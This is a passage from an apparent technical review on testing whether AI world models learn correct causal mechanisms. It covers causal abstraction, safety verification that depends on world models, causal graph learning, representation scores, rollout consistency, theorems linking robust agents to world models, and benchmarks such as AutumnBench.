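The two maps must cover every state of the simple model and every intervention permitted on it. If one intervention contains another, their translations must preserve that relation. In the most common version, constructive abstraction, each variable in the simple model also summarises its own group of variables in the detailed model. The groups don't overlap, and variables outside them are ignored. Geiger and colleagues allow a change of coordinates before grouping the variables, which would recover D and E from a network that stores their sum and difference.

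Suppose a network has two internal units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each equal to $0.1V$, and predicts $T = D + h_1 + h_2$. The proposed summary has a single variable $S$ for the heat from the steam, with $S = 0.2V$ and $T = D + S$, and $\tau$ computes $S$ as $h_1 + h_2$. If the inflow is normal and the valve is 20 points above normal, forcing both units to zero makes the network predict $T = 0$. The corresponding intervention on the summary sets $S$ to zero, which also gives $T = 0$, so the network and the summary agree. Forcing only $h_1$ to zero has no corresponding intervention on the summary, because $S$ would still vary with the valve.

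Suppose another network computes the same two units but predicts $T = D + 0.2V$ directly from its inputs, without using them. Its predictions and units agree with the summary for every input. But when both units are forced to zero, the network still predicts a rise of 4 degrees, while the summary predicts none. A researcher could read the heat from the steam from this network's units, even though its predictions don't depend on them.

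The match is rarely exact, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. It measures the distance between the two results for each intervention and combines the distances, for example by averaging. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) uses such an average as its "abstraction error". The average depends on which interventions it includes. If it covers only changes to the inputs D and V, the network that ignores its units gets a perfect score.

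Khanzadeh and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to certify summaries of their image classifiers. Their method starts with a set of candidate summaries that fit the data. It runs an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, discards those that were wrong, and repeats this until the remaining candidates make the same prediction for every permitted intervention. If the true summary was among the original candidates, those predictions are all correct. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. But some networks bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on, and the certificates could then be invalid without any warning. Twenty more random interventions refuted 69% of these certificates.

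A graph can accurately summarise a network without accurately describing the plant. For example, a simple model with the wrong sign for V→T could exactly summarise a network that makes the same mistake. The graph therefore has to be compared with the plant separately. This is harder because nobody can measure and set every variable in a working plant with perfect precision, as Geiger and colleagues point out researchers can in a neural network.

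### Safety guarantees that depend on a world model

Some AI safety proposals depend on a correct world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can't give strong assurance about powerful AI systems, partly because the systems will face situations the tests didn't cover. It proposes combining a world model with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model".

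The specification for the tank might be that the temperature must never exceed 83 °C. Suppose an AI system proposes to fix the valve at 60%. If the world model is the network that always predicts 80 °C, the verifier can produce a valid proof that the plan is safe, even though the plan heats the tank to 84 °C.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that the safety of world models "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". Checking that a model is well formed isn't enough either. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested explicit game models written by language models. Of 135 models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the average F1 for structure was 0.366. The language models tended to add structure that the games didn't have. The paper points out that safety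 measures such as whether an action can be undone are computed on the model, so a correct planner can't compensate for a mistake in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by requiring the world model to cover all effects relevant to the specification, and to overestimate them if feasible. They also allow a set of world models rather than just one. For the tank, the verifier could check the plan against every rule with $c$ between −1 and 1. Under these rules, fixing the valve at 60% could produce any temperature from 76 to 84 °C, so the verifier would reject the plan. As with the certificates, this works only if the set contains the true model.

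A larger set is safer but more restrictive. If $c$ could be anything between −10 and 10, the verifier would allow the operator to move the valve by at most 1.5 points at a normal inflow, because $10 \times 0.2 \times 1.5 = 3$ degrees. With the controller off, even that small move would warm the real tank by 0.3 degrees, three times the usual noise, so a few repetitions would be enough to rule out the models with $c = 0$ and $c = -1$.

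## Can a world model's own graph or latent variables be scored directly?

Some world models contain an explicit causal graph over named variables. Researchers usually train them in simulators, so they can get the true graph from the simulator's code and score the model's graph against it. This comparison is the closest equivalent to the cryoplant test. Most world models have no such graph and learn from images. An evaluator can still score their latent variables, or the way those variables change over time.

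### World models with an explicit graph

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, built a model called CDL that predicts each variable's next value from the current values of all variables and the agent's action. To decide whether variable $i$ acts on variable $j$, CDL predicts $j$ twice, once with all the inputs and once without $i$, and averages the difference in log-probability:

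$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij}=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(s^j_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t\setminus s^i_t)}\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the set of current values, $a_t$ is the action, and $s_t\setminus s^i_t$ is every current value except that of $i$. CDL draws the arrow if the result, called the conditional mutual information, exceeds a threshold. This is essentially Granger's test with neural networks, one step of history, and the agent's action as an extra input.

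Suppose an agent learns about the tank by moving the valve at random, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The steam then changes the temperature by about 1 degree, against noise of 0.1 degrees. Leaving the valve out of the prediction makes the error variance 101 times larger, so for Gaussian variables the measure is $\tfrac12\ln 101\approx 2.3$. In the settled log, the valve's exact position can be worked out from the inflow, so the measure is zero and CDL drops the real arrow V→T.

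Training two networks for every pair of variables would take a lot of computation, so CDL trains one network per variable and hides inputs with masks. The network turns each input into a list of features and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the inputs, so setting one input's features to minus infinity removes its influence. The final model masks every input that has no arrow to the variable it is predicting, so its prediction can depend only on inputs the graph links to that variable. By contrast, a network without this constraint could compute the heat from the steam but not use it in its predictions.

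CDL assumes faithfulness, no unrecorded variables and no effects within a time step. It also assumes that no variable duplicates another, which excludes the tank with two identical thermometers. For this kind of model, *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) proves that independence tests identify the graph uniquely if faithfulness holds and all arrows run from the current state and action to the next state.

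Wang and colleagues tested CDL in a simulator called the Chemical environment, which has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. When the agent recolours an object, the objects downstream of it in a hidden graph change colour too, with fixed probabilities. Positions are random and affect nothing. They also tested CDL on a simulated robot arm with three blocks and three randomly moving markers as distractions. The baseline is a regularised model that learns its masks directly, with a penalty for each input it uses.

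| Environment | Graph accuracy, CDL | Graph accuracy, regularised model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Chemical, chain | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Chemical, fully connected | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Robot arm | 90.2% | 84.4% |

These figures make the models look better than they are, because accuracy also counts arrows that a model correctly leaves out. An empty graph would be 98.8% accurate on the lathe benchmark. The robot arm has 552 possible arrows, so 90.2% accuracy means about 54 mistakes.

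### Do better graphs go with better predictions?

On states like those in training, CDL predicted about as well as dense models, which use every input for every prediction. Wang and colleagues then moved the objects, or the robot arm's markers, to positions absent from the training data. In some environments the dense models' accuracy fell by 60 to 90%, while CDL's hardly changed. The regularised model, whose graph of the robot arm was worse, also predicted badly on these unfamiliar states. CDL also earned the most reward on them.

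This is good evidence that removing false arrows helps, but much weaker evidence about whether the remaining arrows represent the right effects. The researchers changed only variables that have no effect on the ones they scored, so a model could pass by learning to ignore the changed variables.

An accurate causal graph doesn't necessarily improve predictions on familiar states. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) reports scores above 0.90 on five measures of graph recovery in three Chemical environments, but on familiar states its method predicted only about as well as networks without a causal graph.

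A single graph may also be the wrong target. In the tank, the arrow T→V exists only while the controller is on. Fine-grained causal dynamics learning (FCDL; Hwang and colleagues, 2024) handles this by sorting states into a few groups and learning a graph for each. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds an agent that looks for states where it is unsure about the arrows, then sets a variable and checks how this changes the probabilities of the other variables' next values.

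They used a version of the Chemical environment that switches between two graphs. If the first object is red, a fork or a chain applies, depending on the task, and otherwise a fully connected graph does. At test time they corrupted the values of some objects with noise. The table shows results with two corrupted objects, along with rewards from a robot-arm task in which two objects attract each other only if both are red:

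| Model | Accuracy, fork | Accuracy, chain | Reward, fork | Reward, chain | Reward, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-causal-graph agent | 63% | 52% | 14.7 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| FCDL | 58% | 51% | 14.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| CDL (one graph) | 36% | 35% | 9.4 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary network (no graph) | 31% | 29% | 6.5 | 7.4 | 2.1 |

Models with several graphs clearly did best. But with magnets, CDL scored lower than the network with no graph, so a single graph can be worse than none when the causal relations change. The new agent's lead over FCDL is uncertain. If the paper's error figures are standard deviations over its eight runs, the five-point gap in the first column is smaller than its standard error of about six.

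Zhao and colleagues compare the learned graphs with the true ones only in pictures, so they give no graph score to compare with these rewards. The models also differ in more than their graphs. The experiments suggest that a better graph helps when conditions change, but they don't show how much a given improvement in graph score would raise the reward.

### Variables that the model has to find

All of these models receive their variables from the simulator. A model that learns from camera images has to find its own, and an evaluator needs to know whether it found the right ones. Suppose the true factors $z$ produce an observation $x=g(z)$, and the model's encoder $f$ turns the observation into latent variables. The encoder has identified the factors up to a class of transformations if $f(g(z))=h(z)$ for some $h$ in that class. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*,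 list three common classes:

- **Permutation and rescaling:** each latent variable is one factor multiplied by a constant. For the tank, $(2T, -V, 0.5D, 3Q)$ would count as a perfect answer.
- **Elementwise nonlinear:** each latent variable is a smooth, invertible function of one factor.
- **Affine:** the latent variables are an invertible linear mixture of the factors, possibly with constants added.

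The network that stored the inflow $D$ and an unrelated pressure $E$ as $s=D+E$ and $u=D-E$ identified them only up to an affine transformation. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. Kori and Russo argue that how a learned world model may differ from the true one depends on the component. For example, a linear mixture may be acceptable for the latent state as a whole, but separate entities may only be reordered.

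The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each factor with a different latent variable, chooses the pairing with the highest correlations, and averages their absolute values:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lvert C_{j,\pi(j)}\rvert$$

Here $d$ is the number of factors, $\pi$ is a pairing, and $C$ contains the correlations between factors and latent variables. If D and E are independent and have equal variance, the network that stores $s$ and $u$ has an MCC of 0.71, although neither of its variables isolates a factor. Another common score, R², measures how much of the factors' variance a simple predictor can recover from the latent variables. This network has an R² of 1, because a linear predictor can recover D and E exactly from $s$ and $u$.

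Joshi and colleagues argue that each score makes assumptions about the factors and the encoder, and gives systematically wrong results when those assumptions don't hold. To show this, they constructed latent variables directly from known factors instead of training encoders, so they knew what a sensible score would be.

When the factors were strongly correlated, the MCC of a representation that mixed them rose as high as 0.97. For example, suppose a network stores $2D+E$ and $D+2E$. Its MCC is 0.89 if D and E are independent, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. This is a serious problem for plants with controllers. In the tank's settled log, almost any mixture of valve and inflow would have a perfect MCC.

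Many latent variables also inflate the MCC, because some will match a factor by chance. According to Joshi and colleagues, the MCC of purely random latent variables grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of latent variables and $n$ the number of samples. With 1,000 latent variables and 100 samples, this is about 0.37. A third score, DCI disentanglement, measures whether each latent variable matters for only one factor. It stayed perfect even when the representation had lost nine of ten factors.

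R² handled correlated factors and surplus or random latent variables, but it can't distinguish a mixture of factors from separate ones. None of the scores shows whether a missing factor matters. For example, when the tank has settled and its controller is off, D and V determine both T and Q. A model that stores only D and V therefore loses no information, but a model that stores only T and Q can't recover D and V.

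More data would remove chance matches but not the other errors. Evaluators should therefore follow Petersen's recommendation for graphs, and also score representations they know to be random or mixed up.

### Finding the factors of the light tunnel

Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover causal variables, and often the graph that connects them, from raw observations such as images. Most of its methods have succeeded on synthetic data that match their assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three of these methods on the light tunnel, one of the causal chambers.

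The true factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. The methods received camera images, sensor readings or both. A computer set the factors, so the researchers could make them follow whatever causal model each method assumes. Only the physical process that turns the factors into observations was outside their control. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about that process, not whether natural causes follow the assumed kind of model.

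An ordinary network trained on labelled images reliably recovered all five factors, so the images contain enough information to identify them. Reflections from the polarisers' frames reveal the individual angles. The researchers also repeated each experiment with a simulator that produces realistic, noise-free images and readings from the same inputs.

**Contrastive CRL** compares data from normal operation with data from interventions on each factor. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 from normal operation and 10,000 for each of the five interventions. On simulated images it had an MCC of 0.89 and an SHD of 2. On real images its MCC fell to 0.29 and its SHD rose to 7.6, averaged over five runs with random starting weights.

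The researchers chose the cutoff that returned as many arrows as the true graph has, which they note is impossible without knowing the true graph. Because the totals match, every wrong arrow comes with a missing one. The SHD here counts a reversed arrow twice, so an SHD of 2 means one wrong arrow, and 7.6 means almost four on average. The five runs on real images produced very different graphs.

**Multiview CRL** estimates the factors shared by several kinds of observation. It recovered the three colours from the images, the electric current and the first light sensors. It failed to recover either polariser angle from the images and that polariser's angle sensor, although this should have been easier because the sensor measures the angle almost directly. The part of the model that processed the sensor data worked, but the part that processed the images did not recover the angle. Results on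 simulated data were similar.

CITRIS uses time series in which some factor is often set at random, along with a record of which one. It received a sequence of 100,000 steps, 80,000 of them for training. The latent variables assigned to a factor predicted it with an average R² of 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, where a perfect model would score 1. The highest R² for predicting a factor from variables assigned to something else should have been close to zero, but it was above 0.6 in both cases.

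Gamella and colleagues conclude that contrastive CRL is highly sensitive to noise in the observations. Their conclusion seems convincing because the method worked when they removed the noise and kept nearly everything else the same. They suggest that noise makes interventions harder to detect.

The other two failures are harder to explain, since both methods also failed without noise. The team reproduced experiments from the original papers, consulted developers of two of the methods and searched over many settings, but they can't rule out an unsuitable network architecture or too little data. They also skipped a step that CITRIS's developers used to choose the best version of the model, because it requires the true factors. Their checks during training suggested that skipping it made little difference.

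They consider only failure on this test informative, because a method that can't handle a simple light tunnel will probably struggle with a more complex system, but one that passes might still fail elsewhere. For a plant, the ordinary network's success may matter more. Engineers who can label even some of the data with the true variables can avoid much of this problem.

### Scoring the dynamics

A world model can store the right variables and still predict badly how they will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, therefore score the changes themselves. Let $z_t$ be the latent state that the model infers from its observations up to time $t$, $s_t$ the true state and $\hat f$ the model's rule for predicting the next latent state. Once the model has seen enough observations, it is faithful if two conditions hold:

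$$\hat f(z_t,a_t)=z_{t+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_t=z'_{t'}\ \Rightarrow\ s_t=s'_{t'}$$

The first, called equivariance, requires the predicted latent state to equal the one the model infers after the action has happened. The second requires that two situations with the same latent state also have the same true state. Causal abstraction imposes a similar consistency requirement but lets the simpler model discard information.

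The second condition is necessary because a model can meet the first by leaving out almost everything. A model of the tank that stored only the inflow, which nothing else affects, could predict its own latent state as well as possible without representing the temperature.

This definition of faithfulness doesn't depend on how the model arranges its variables. The network that stores $s$ and $u$ has two false arrows and an MCC of 0.71, but ignoring noise, it satisfies both conditions. An evaluator doesn't need to match latent variables to named ones, or even have a causal graph. However, the result doesn't show which variable acts on which.

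To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the model the start of an episode, then had it predict many steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) is the R² between these predictions and the latent states the model infers from the real observations. A score of 100% means the predictions match those states exactly, and 0% means they are no better than always predicting the average. For the second condition, they trained separate networks to recover the true state from the latent one.

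The choice of actions matters, because the three rules that fit the tank's settled log equally well would also have the same LRC on it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used random actions for their main evaluation, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated it with actions chosen by each model's own controller.

The researchers tested three kinds of world model on simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states, and a separate planner uses it to choose actions. The researchers trained some versions on the true state and others on images.

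The table shows four versions on CartPole. Those that learned from images received one video frame at a time, plus the true speeds of the cart and pole:

| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97% | 83% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and speeds | 80% | 5% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100% | 100% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and speeds | 99% | 94% | 195 |

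TD-MPC2 performed almost equally well whether its 30-step predictions were good or nearly useless. LeWM with images predicted 30 steps well but earned little reward, because swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps. Reward is therefore a poor measure of how accurately a model has learned the dynamics.

TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor dynamics because it plans only three steps ahead and learns how valuable each state is. The researchers also tested planning with the dynamics alone, after removing the parts that predict rewards, predict values and choose actions. The versions trained on true states still scored about 900 on the pendulum and CartPole, while those trained on images reached only about 550 and 400 respectively, even with long planning horizons. Both versions succeeded on the arm task, where looking one step ahead was enough.

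In a larger TD-MPC2 model, trained on 30 tasks with true states as input, high reward again did not imply high LRC. Across the tasks, the correlation between reward and LRC after 30 steps was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. On most walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero.

Testing whether the true state can be recovered from the latent variables can also miss bad predictions. In one experiment, the researchers gave a planner the true CartPole state and added noise only to its predictions. LRC and reward fell, but the state remained perfectly recoverable, so MCC or R² for the latent variables would have stayed high.

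Images are difficult partly because a single frame doesn't show speed. Giving TD-MPC2 the true speeds along with three frames raised its LRC after 10 steps from 30% to 81%, but this didn't help DreamerV3. The form of the observations also matters. The researchers passed the true state through fixed, invertible transformations, which scramble the numbers without losing information. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer of it, but failed with two or three. As with the light tunnel, the observations contained the necessary information, but the model couldn't always learn to use it.

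The paper's abstract states that none of the models solved a task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This seems too strong, because LeWM with the true state solved CartPole and had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps. Elsewhere the researchers describe their results more cautiously, as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. The three main tasks are simple and deterministic, so the results don't show how often the assumption fails in more complicated systems.

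## Can a model's behaviour show that it learned the right mechanism?

TD-MPC2 could swing up a pole while predicting the pole's motion badly, so success at one task under one set of conditions is weak evidence of an accurate world model. Success under many changed conditions is much stronger evidence, because two theorems show that if an AI system does well under enough such changes, one can reconstruct how its environment works from its decisions alone.

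### Good decisions under every intervention

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby proves much less than the claim people often cite it for, that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. The "model" in that theorem, they note, could be a rule that picks the same action in every state. Richens and Everitt's own theorem concerns agents that keep making good decisions when someone intervenes on their environment.

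Suppose an AI system decides whether to sell or scrap each batch from the tank without inspecting it. Selling a good batch earns 1, selling a bad one loses 1, and scrapping earns nothing. The tank's controller is off, so there is no feedback loop. A tester tells the system about each intervention on the tank and records only whether it sells or scraps the batch.

If 80% of batches are good when the valve is held open, selling earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the system should sell. This decision reveals only that it acts as if more than half the batches were good. To learn more, the tester describes a gamble. With probability $q$ the valve is held open, and otherwise someone spoils the batch. Selling now earns

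$$0.6\,q-(1-q)=1.6\,q-1$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.625. The tester varies $q$ and finds the point at which the system switches from scrapping to selling. If $p$ is the share of good batches with the valve open, the switch comes at $q=1/(2p)$, so a switch at 0.625 gives $p=0.8$.

The tester then repeats this with the valve held closed. If the share of good batches is different, the valve affects quality. The full procedure does the same for the other variables, forcing all but one of them at a time, and so recovers both the graph and its probabilities. It relies on several assumptions:

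- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. Selling or scrapping a batch satisfies this, but moving the valve doesn't.
- No single decision rule is best in every possible environment. If selling were always best, the system could do well without knowing anything about the tank.
- The agent makes good decisions under every "local" intervention, which sets a variable or transforms its value without looking at the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions.
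- The tester knows the payoffs and the list of variables, which have finitely many values and no loops.

Under these assumptions, an agent's optimal decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect its payoff, including variables the agent never observes. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, which have zero probability if the environment is drawn from a smooth distribution.

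The result also holds approximately for imperfect agents. An agent's regret is how much less it earns on average than the best possible decision would. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows. In the example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between $q=0.56$ and $q=0.69$, which would put the estimate of $p$ between 0.73 and 0.89.

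This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the tester sees decisions under interventions as well as passive data. Together, the two results imply that no amount of training can guarantee an agent that copes with every intervention if the training data and the assumptions built into the learning method don't determine the causal graph. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new conditions contains a hidden causal discovery problem.

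The theorem arguably assumes much of what it proves, since an agent that makes the right decision under every intervention is already answering causal questions correctly. It is still surprising that a single choice between selling and scrapping can reveal how all the upstream variables affect one another. A more practical problem is that the first assumption excludes any system that runs the tank. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such systems, since they use this assumption mainly to simplify it.

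"Learning a causal model" also has a weak meaning here. It means someone could work out the model from the agent's decisions, even if the agent were only a lookup table.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents that do act on their environment. Here a world model is a list of transition probabilities, one for each way an action could take the environment from one state to another. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the environment's full state, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must be able to pursue goals made of many steps, including goals of the form "do this or that". For every goal with at most $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible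 chance.

Suppose the tester wants to know the probability $p$ that opening the valve warms a cold tank at the next step. She gives the agent a choice of two goals:

- Press the red button, then open the valve on a cold tank 50 times, with the tank warming at most $r$ times.
- Press the green button, then do the same, with the tank warming more than $r$ times.

The agent can't influence how often the valve works, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. If $p=0.7$, a perfect agent presses green while $r$ is small and switches to red when $r$ reaches 35. Dividing 35 by 50 gives the probability. For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

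$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt takes two steps and the button adds one, so $n=101$. With $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent with $\delta=0.9$, which may fail far more often, if it can handle goals with 450 attempts. An agent that is competent at long tasks must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

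The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If opening the valve has a one in a thousand chance of bursting a pipe, the error for the first agent could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so its behaviour would be compatible with a model in which the pipe never bursts. Agents that optimise only for the next step need no model of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent, which behaves optimally whatever those probabilities are.

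They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model was still low and shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons achieves at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. The paper also shows that simpler choices are enough, such as one between the valve working several times in a row and failing several times in a row.

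His third extension covers agents that can't see the full state. Oddly, the theorem holds even if the agent sees nothing, because the goals have no deadline and an agent that acts at random will eventually make all 50 attempts. It needs knowledge of the environment only when it chooses a button. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, and that it might also fail if slow success counted for less.

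This makes the theorem less informative about ordinary competence. The proof that the agent must have a world model relies on goals that amount to questions about probabilities. An agent that keeps a tank at 80 °C, or even completes a long list of useful tasks, may never face such a goal.

The recovered model also leaves some causal questions open. If temperature and quality both change within one time step, the transition probabilities don't determine which acts on the other. An agent could therefore reach every goal with its usual actions and still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed the temperature in a new way. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to the environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment. They also stress that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the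 agent uses one to plan.

### Good directions from a bad map

Many AI systems that predict well fall far short of the standards set by these theorems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on directions for journeys in Manhattan. Each example contained a start, a destination and the turns between them. The researchers took the journeys from taxi records and computed routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One training set contained the shortest routes, another the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third random walks.

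The networks seemed to have learned the map. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

But making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned how a game works. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A column is a legal move until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

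They therefore added two tests based on longer sequences. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. This is the compression test. If two routes lead to different situations, some sequence of turns is possible after one but not the other, and the network should recognise it. This is the distinction test. They also tried detours, replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it considered least likely. These are the results, with scores between 0 and 1 for the first two tests:

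| Training routes | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The researchers also tried to draw a street map from the routes generated by the network trained on random walks. To fit those routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes don't explain the network's bad map.

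Some of the low scores may reflect the training goal rather than a failure to learn the streets. Training on shortest routes can lead a network to give legal but pointless turns a very low probability, and the tests count any turn with a probability below 1% as rejected. But this can't explain why the network failed to find a route after a detour, or why the network trained on random walks often failed the compression test.

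A detour is an intervention because someone other than the network chooses the turn. The network trained on random walks performed best with detours, probably because its training data showed what follows from all kinds of turns, much as random valve movements would reveal the effect of steam. Its remaining errors had no visible effect when 10% of turns were detours and showed up only when detours were much more frequent, so a test that stopped at 10% would have missed them.

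### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the known mechanism is Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

An ellipse fitted to past positions can predict an orbit this well without representing force. The researchers therefore trained the network further on small amounts of data from new tasks whose answers depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the network already represented orbits in those terms, it should generalise correctly from few examples. Across 100 such tasks, it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

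One task was to predict the force on a planet. For our own solar system, the researchers provided 1% of the true forces, and the network's other predictions were poor. They then trained it on force data from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to find the law its predictions followed. In five samples of solar systems they found five different laws, none of them close to Newton's. One was

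$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't even include the distance between the bodies. A comparison model that received the true physical state recovered the correct law every time.

The force test may be partly unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet follows almost the same orbit as a heavier one. The planet's mass makes the sun wobble, but Jupiter moves our sun by only about a third of the smallest distance the network's input could show. The network may therefore have had no way to infer the mass. However, this doesn't explain a law that leaves out distance, since the input shows how far apart the bodies are.

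The researchers found a possible explanation using a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network seemed to have kept the information it needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols stand for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly. Coordinates read off the network's representation of the symbols had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or forces.

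They gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. Networks that saw a long history of positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while those that saw only the most recent positions developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

This is good evidence that transformers can learn the mechanism, and that the earlier failure came partly from how the researchers presented the data. But it also shows that a model can easily predict accurately with either solution. The best design also depends on the mechanism. A short history suits gravity because two recent positions are enough to determine the next one. If a plant's product responds an hour after a valve moves, a network with a short history would miss the effect.

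### Exploring first, answering questions later

The map and orbit networks learned from data that someone else had chosen. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the system under test run its own experiments. In the paper's protocol, WorldTest, the system first explores an environment with no reward or time limit, and can reset it at any time. It then faces a new task in a modified version of that environment. The score depends only on its behaviour in that task, so the same test works for people and for any kind of AI system.

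The researchers used this protocol to build AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants. Each has three tasks:

- **Prediction:** choose which of six images correctly fills in the hidden part of a final frame.
- **Change detection:** notice when one of the world's rules has changed, and report the first moment at which this becomes visible.
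- **Planning:** bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The study tested 517 people and five AI models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher in every environment and on every type of task. More expensive models did steadily better in 25 of the environments, but not reliably better in the other 18.

The comparison favours people, though. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, whereas each model had one attempt. If six of the 20 people solved each planning problem, the human score would be 100%, but a model with the same 30% chance of solving each problem would score about 30%. The researchers chose this measure because many participants made little effort, but it doesn't compare a typical person with a typical model run. Models have also improved greatly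 since 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

The differences in how people and models explored may be more informative. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of each model's. Claude never reset the environment in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to test whether a single change matters. The models did this much less. In the prediction task, the models also often kept applying a rule they had learned earlier, even after noticing evidence against it. Warrier and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that resets cause better learning.

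### Using the known mechanism to choose the tests

In all these experiments the researchers knew the mechanism, whether it was the street map, the law of gravitation or the program behind each grid world. This gave them the right answers and helped them find questions that a wrong model was likely to fail.

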